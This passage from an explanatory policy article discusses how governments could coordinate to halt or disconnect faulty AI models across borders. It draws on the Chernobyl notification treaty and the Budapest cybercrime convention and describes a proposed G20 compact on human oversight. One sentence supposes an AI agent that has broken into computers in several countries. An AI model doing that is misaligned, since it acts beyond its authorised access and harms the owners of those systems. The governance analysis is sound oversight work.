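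If British officials discovered the fault first, they could tell hospitals to disconnect the model, but the provider would decide whether to restore the earlier version. They would have to persuade the provider to act or ask American officials to order it to.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Governments could agree on some procedures in advance without giving anyone the power to halt a model across borders. An agreement could name an office in each country that can be reached at any hour, and set out how to prove that a halt request is genuine. It could require a government to warn other countries before halting a model that their hospitals use, unless the delay would be dangerous. It could also require companies to preserve logs for foreign investigators.

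Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on what governments should tell one another about a radioactive release. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The guidelines gave negotiators a text to start from, and governments adopted a treaty on early notification by 26 September, only five months after the explosion. A draft on AI could save time in the same way, but Chernobyl also suggests that governments may not make it binding until after a disaster.

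The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime is closer to what an AI emergency would need. Each member country must keep a contact point open day and night to help others preserve evidence and locate suspects. These offices could probably help trace an AI agent that had broken into computers in several countries. The convention doesn't require a government to shut down a faulty model at another's request, and China isn't a member.

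Rival governments would have reason to distrust such a request. China might suspect that an American warning was meant to damage a Chinese company, and the United States might not want to reveal a weakness that China's hackers could use. An agreement limited to warnings and contact points is more likely to succeed than one that includes orders to halt, because it would require less of both sides.

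On 30 November 2026, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Korea and the EU, so it could bring together most of the governments whose companies build the leading models.

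G20 members normally adopt declarations by consensus, and the declarations aren't legally binding, so the compact couldn't by itself force a company to withdraw a model. The subjects announced so far don't include a duty to halt a model at another country's request. The part on disclosure could be useful sooner. If American officials took no more than an hour to pass on a provider's report of dropped decimal points, British hospitals could stop using the dose calculator before their own staff noticed the error.
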